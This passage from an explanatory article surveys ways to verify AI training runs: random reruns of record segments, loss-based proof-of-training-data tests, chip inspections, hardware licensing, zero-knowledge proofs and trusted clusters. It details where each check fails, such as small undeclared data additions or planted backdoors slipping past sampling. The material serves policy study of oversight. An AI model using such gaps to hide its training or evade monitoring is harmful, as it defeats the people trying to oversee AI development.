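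Nobody has built this system. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features or were in places governments might not be able to find. The same chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and there is not yet a reliable way to distinguish these programs from AI training. Shavit would exempt some chips until that problem is solved, so the scheme could give assurances only about the remaining chips.

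### How many checks are enough

If a share q of the segments in a record is false and the verifier reruns n of them, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

If 1 per cent of the segments are false and 300 are checked at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. This chance hardly depends on the total number of segments, as long as that number is large. In a run of 10,000 segments, 300 checks would repeat 3 per cent of the training, which would cost about $82,500 for a run as expensive as Olmo 3's.

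The calculation assumes that the developer finalised the record before the verifier chose the segments, and that the record covers the whole run. It also assumes that rerunning a false segment always exposes it. If a rerun exposed a false segment only half the time, the chance of detection would fall to about 78 per cent.

The weakest assumption is that 1 per cent of the segments are false. A developer with something small to hide might need only one false segment out of 10,000, and 300 random checks would find it just 3 per cent of the time. If Olmo's main training mix were divided into that many segments, each would hold about 590 million tokens, enough for some 4,500 novels. Random checks can therefore catch a company that misreports a substantial part of its data, but they could easily miss a few thousand pirated books.

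With shorter segments, the developer could hide less but would have to save more checkpoints. For a model with 405 billion weights, 10,000 checkpoints would take up about eight petabytes, not counting the other data needed to resume training.

The same formula gives the number of chips to inspect. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses about 4,030 of them for a year, which would add about 1.3 × 10^26 operations beyond the legal limit. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of the 4,030 will take at least one in any given month. A randomly chosen chip then has a 3.8 per cent chance of revealing the run, and about 60 inspections a year would have a 90 per cent chance of finding it. For a run a fiftieth of that size, the same chance of detection would require nearly 3,000 inspections a year.

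Shavit estimated that catching a training run of 10^25 operations among ten million chips of a more powerful type would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

### Proof of training data

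Rerunning segments takes a lot of computation, so a dishonest developer might invent much of the record and hope that the verifier could check only a few segments. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed a test that needs less computation and can be applied to every segment. They call any method of showing a verifier which data produced a model a "proof of training data", though their own tests provide statistical evidence rather than mathematical proof.

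Their main test uses the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. They measure the effect like this:

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen texts} - \text{loss on } d$$

For a text d from the declared data and a checkpoint W, M is W's average loss on unseen texts minus its loss on d. If those losses are 3.0 and 2.8, M is 0.2. In experiments with models of up to one billion weights, average M peaked at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the texts and then slowly declined. If there is no such peak for the declared texts, the model probably did not train on them at the recorded time.

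The developer must also derive the model's random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, so changing one character of the dataset would change both. As a result, there is no known efficient way for a developer who has finished training to work backwards to a more acceptable dataset that appears to lead to the same trained weights.

These tests use about 1.3 per cent as much computing power as the original training when the verifier samples 1 per cent of the data. Reruns add to this. The tests reliably detected when a developer had left out declared data, so they could expose a company that falsely claimed to have trained on safety examples.

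These methods are much worse at finding data that the developer added without declaring it, because the verifier can't test for texts it doesn't have. A large addition makes the weights change by a suspicious amount between two checkpoints, and a rerun can then confirm it. A modest addition to a few segments goes undetected. Choi and colleagues accept that their method therefore cannot detect copyright violations or deliberately planted backdoors, which are two of the main reasons to check training data.

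*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside training and partly closes this gap. At every step, the program adds a fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data to a signed log, and it replays a random 1 per cent of the steps to check them. In the paper's experiments, it almost always detected undeclared additions as well as omissions, at least in the amounts that researchers have found sufficient to poison a model. It made training a model with 2.02 billion weights at most 19 per cent slower.

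This is a working prototype, but the team measured those costs on only two chips at a time. The team also designed it mainly for researchers who want to show that their published results are honest. The faster version depends on the developer being unable to forge or alter the checking program, which runs on the developer's own machines. That assumption may be reasonable for a university laboratory, but much less so for a government with skilled hackers.

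### Six layers of verification

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examined how rival states could check each other's compliance. The team, led by researchers at the think tank RAND, split the problem into four questions: whether each country described its declared AI work accurately, whether that work followed the rules, whether its known data centres did any undeclared work, and whether it has hidden data centres.

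They propose six layers, each of which could in principle answer all four questions:

| Layer | How it would work | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips certify which programs, models and data they have run | Some features are on sale, but attackers can probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | Proposed, with the analysis of the recordings still unsolved |
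| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much work chips did, and trusted computers rerun samples of it | The combined system is a proposal, but prototypes exist for the reruns |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Each state investigates with its own agencies | Already common in arms control |

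The layers of verification are useful together because they fail for different reasons. For example, a flaw in a chip does not help a government stop an engineer from reporting a violation. But a country that wants to cheat will exploit whatever is checked least well, so excellent checks on declared data centres are of little use if nobody looks for hidden ones.

Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get round the first three layers until substantial further research is done. Features built into the chips would give the clearest view of what the chips do but are the hardest to repair. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices are easier to replace and to design for security. The working paper *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps as the default, with their recordings examined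 on computers cut off from outside networks.

The layers are meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Olmo 3, hiring software and most medical AI would fall below that scale. Regulators of smaller systems don't need a worldwide register of chips, because they already know which company they are dealing with. They could instead require a signed record of the training run and rerun parts of the training.

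### Hardware that enforces the rules

Hardware could also prevent a developer from breaking a rule. In one version, a chip would run at full speed only if it regularly received a digital licence, which the verifier would issue after checking the chip's recent work. Another proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would put a secure device next to the AI chip. The device could monitor the chip's communications or, in stricter versions, stop it from doing unauthorised work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes plans under which a large training run could begin only after all the required parties had approved it cryptographically.

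These are all proposals, and the same taxonomy cites an assessment that remote enforcement through hardware is "highly speculative". The chips would have to resist tampering by owners who could take them apart in private.

Even perfect hardware could enforce only rules that can be written as precise tests. For example, a chip could block training on a dataset whose hash was not on an approved list, but it could not verify that the people in the dataset had consented. A regulator would have to investigate that before approving the hash.

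### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation was correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The developer first commits to the weights and data with short codes, much like hashes. It then expresses each step of the training as equations and produces a proof that the committed numbers satisfy them. Checking the proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing it is extremely slow.

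The largest training proofs so far cover models with 13 billion weights. They apply to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step takes about two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes another prototype, which ties the proof to the declared data. It took 17 to 31 seconds per step, and a laptop could check the final proof in under a fifth of a second.

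These methods are far from able to prove the full training of a large model. Olmo's base model took about 47 days to train. At 1,000 times the computation, the same cluster would need almost 130 years to prove that training, and probably longer because pre-training changes every weight.

A developer can avoid this computation by proving something less ambitious. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which a developer commits to a finished model before an auditor chooses the test questions, and then proves the model's score. The developer cannot tune the model to the questions or substitute a better model, and does not have to reveal the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proof covers only the finished model's performance, so it would help to enforce a rule about behaviour but would provide no information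 about the training data.

Random sampling might eventually make proofs of full training affordable. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang published a design in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The developer commits to intermediate results throughout the run, and an independent device records hashes of the traffic between groups of chips. The developer then proves only the small parts that an auditor selects. They estimate that this would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, and that a deployable demonstration would take about three years.

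No one has built the design, and it depends on solving 13 open problems. It also leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Developers increasingly rely on both for their most capable models, so the design would need to expand considerably to cover a typical leading model.

### What a genuine record can and cannot prove

With a genuine record, a verifier can calculate how much computing power the run used and compare it with the legal threshold or with power-meter readings. The verifier can also confirm that a declared dataset was present. Shavit adds that a verifier can determine the share of training steps that used reinforcement learning, so a regulator could in principle cap that share. Those steps are harder to authenticate than pre-training steps because the model writes its own answers during training, so the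 developer cannot commit to them in advance.

Proving that data was absent is much harder. A complete log can show that no other data entered a particular run, but fine-tuning usually starts from an existing model. If the chatbot company bought a model trained on stolen conversations, its own record could be accurate and still omit them, so the verifier would need the earlier model's record too. Hashes also identify only exact text, so a hash search for a forbidden document would miss a translation or a paraphrase.

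Text written by another model causes a similar difficulty. The verifier may be able to prove from the record that the company trained on a certain file of practice conversations, but not who or what wrote them. To find that out, the verifier would have to examine the other model's output logs, which may belong to a different company. The same problem would affect deletion orders that cover synthetic text.

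A rerun can confirm that a reward program scored a reply 0.8, but it can't show what the score measures. If the chatbot company calls its reward model "conversation quality", the verifier could test whether the scores predict how long users stay. A strong link would be suspicious, but people also tend to stay longer in good conversations. The verifier would therefore have to look at the raters' instructions and at replies where quality and engagement conflict. A scorer like Chai's might not appear in the record.

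Logs do not record intent, so a prosecutor applying a law against "knowingly" training a harmful chatbot would learn more from internal emails and from the people who chose the reward. Whistleblowers and interviews, the least technical of the six layers, may be the most useful for establishing intent.

### Secrets and the power to inspect

Developers object that a training record contains nearly everything a competitor would want to steal. The usual answer is to check the record on a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides have inspected and that has no outside connection. The developer would first give the verifier only hashes of the record's files, and later load the files into the cluster. The cluster would confirm that the files matched the hashes, run the agreed tests and report little more than whether the model had passed.

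Lawfare argues that using a program is safer than sending human inspectors, because inspectors remember what they see, while both sides can read the program in advance and confirm that it reveals only the agreed result. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated the idea in a small pilot. The pilot dealt with confidential safety tests, so it doesn't show that a cluster could protect the full record of a leading model's training.

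*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* also proposes a method that might reveal less to the verifier. It would check only that a data centre's work lacks a pattern that training a leading model would necessarily produce. The company could keep serving its customers without disclosing what it was running. This could help enforce a pause, but not a rule about particular data.

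The objection about power is harder to answer. A government that can see what every large data centre is doing could favour certain companies or suppress research it dislikes, and if chips need a licence, it could shut down a rival's business. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, or letting the verifier see each licence but not refuse it. They would also limit monitoring to very large projects. Shavit replies that the public should also worry about private companies that control huge numbers of chips without meaningful oversight.

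The size limit protects small developers only while it stays high. As chips and training methods improve, developers will need fewer chips to build a model of a given ability, and governments will be tempted to monitor smaller and smaller projects. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could then prevent violations indefinitely. They would use verification mainly to watch the newest models, so that societies can prepare defences before similar abilities become widely available.
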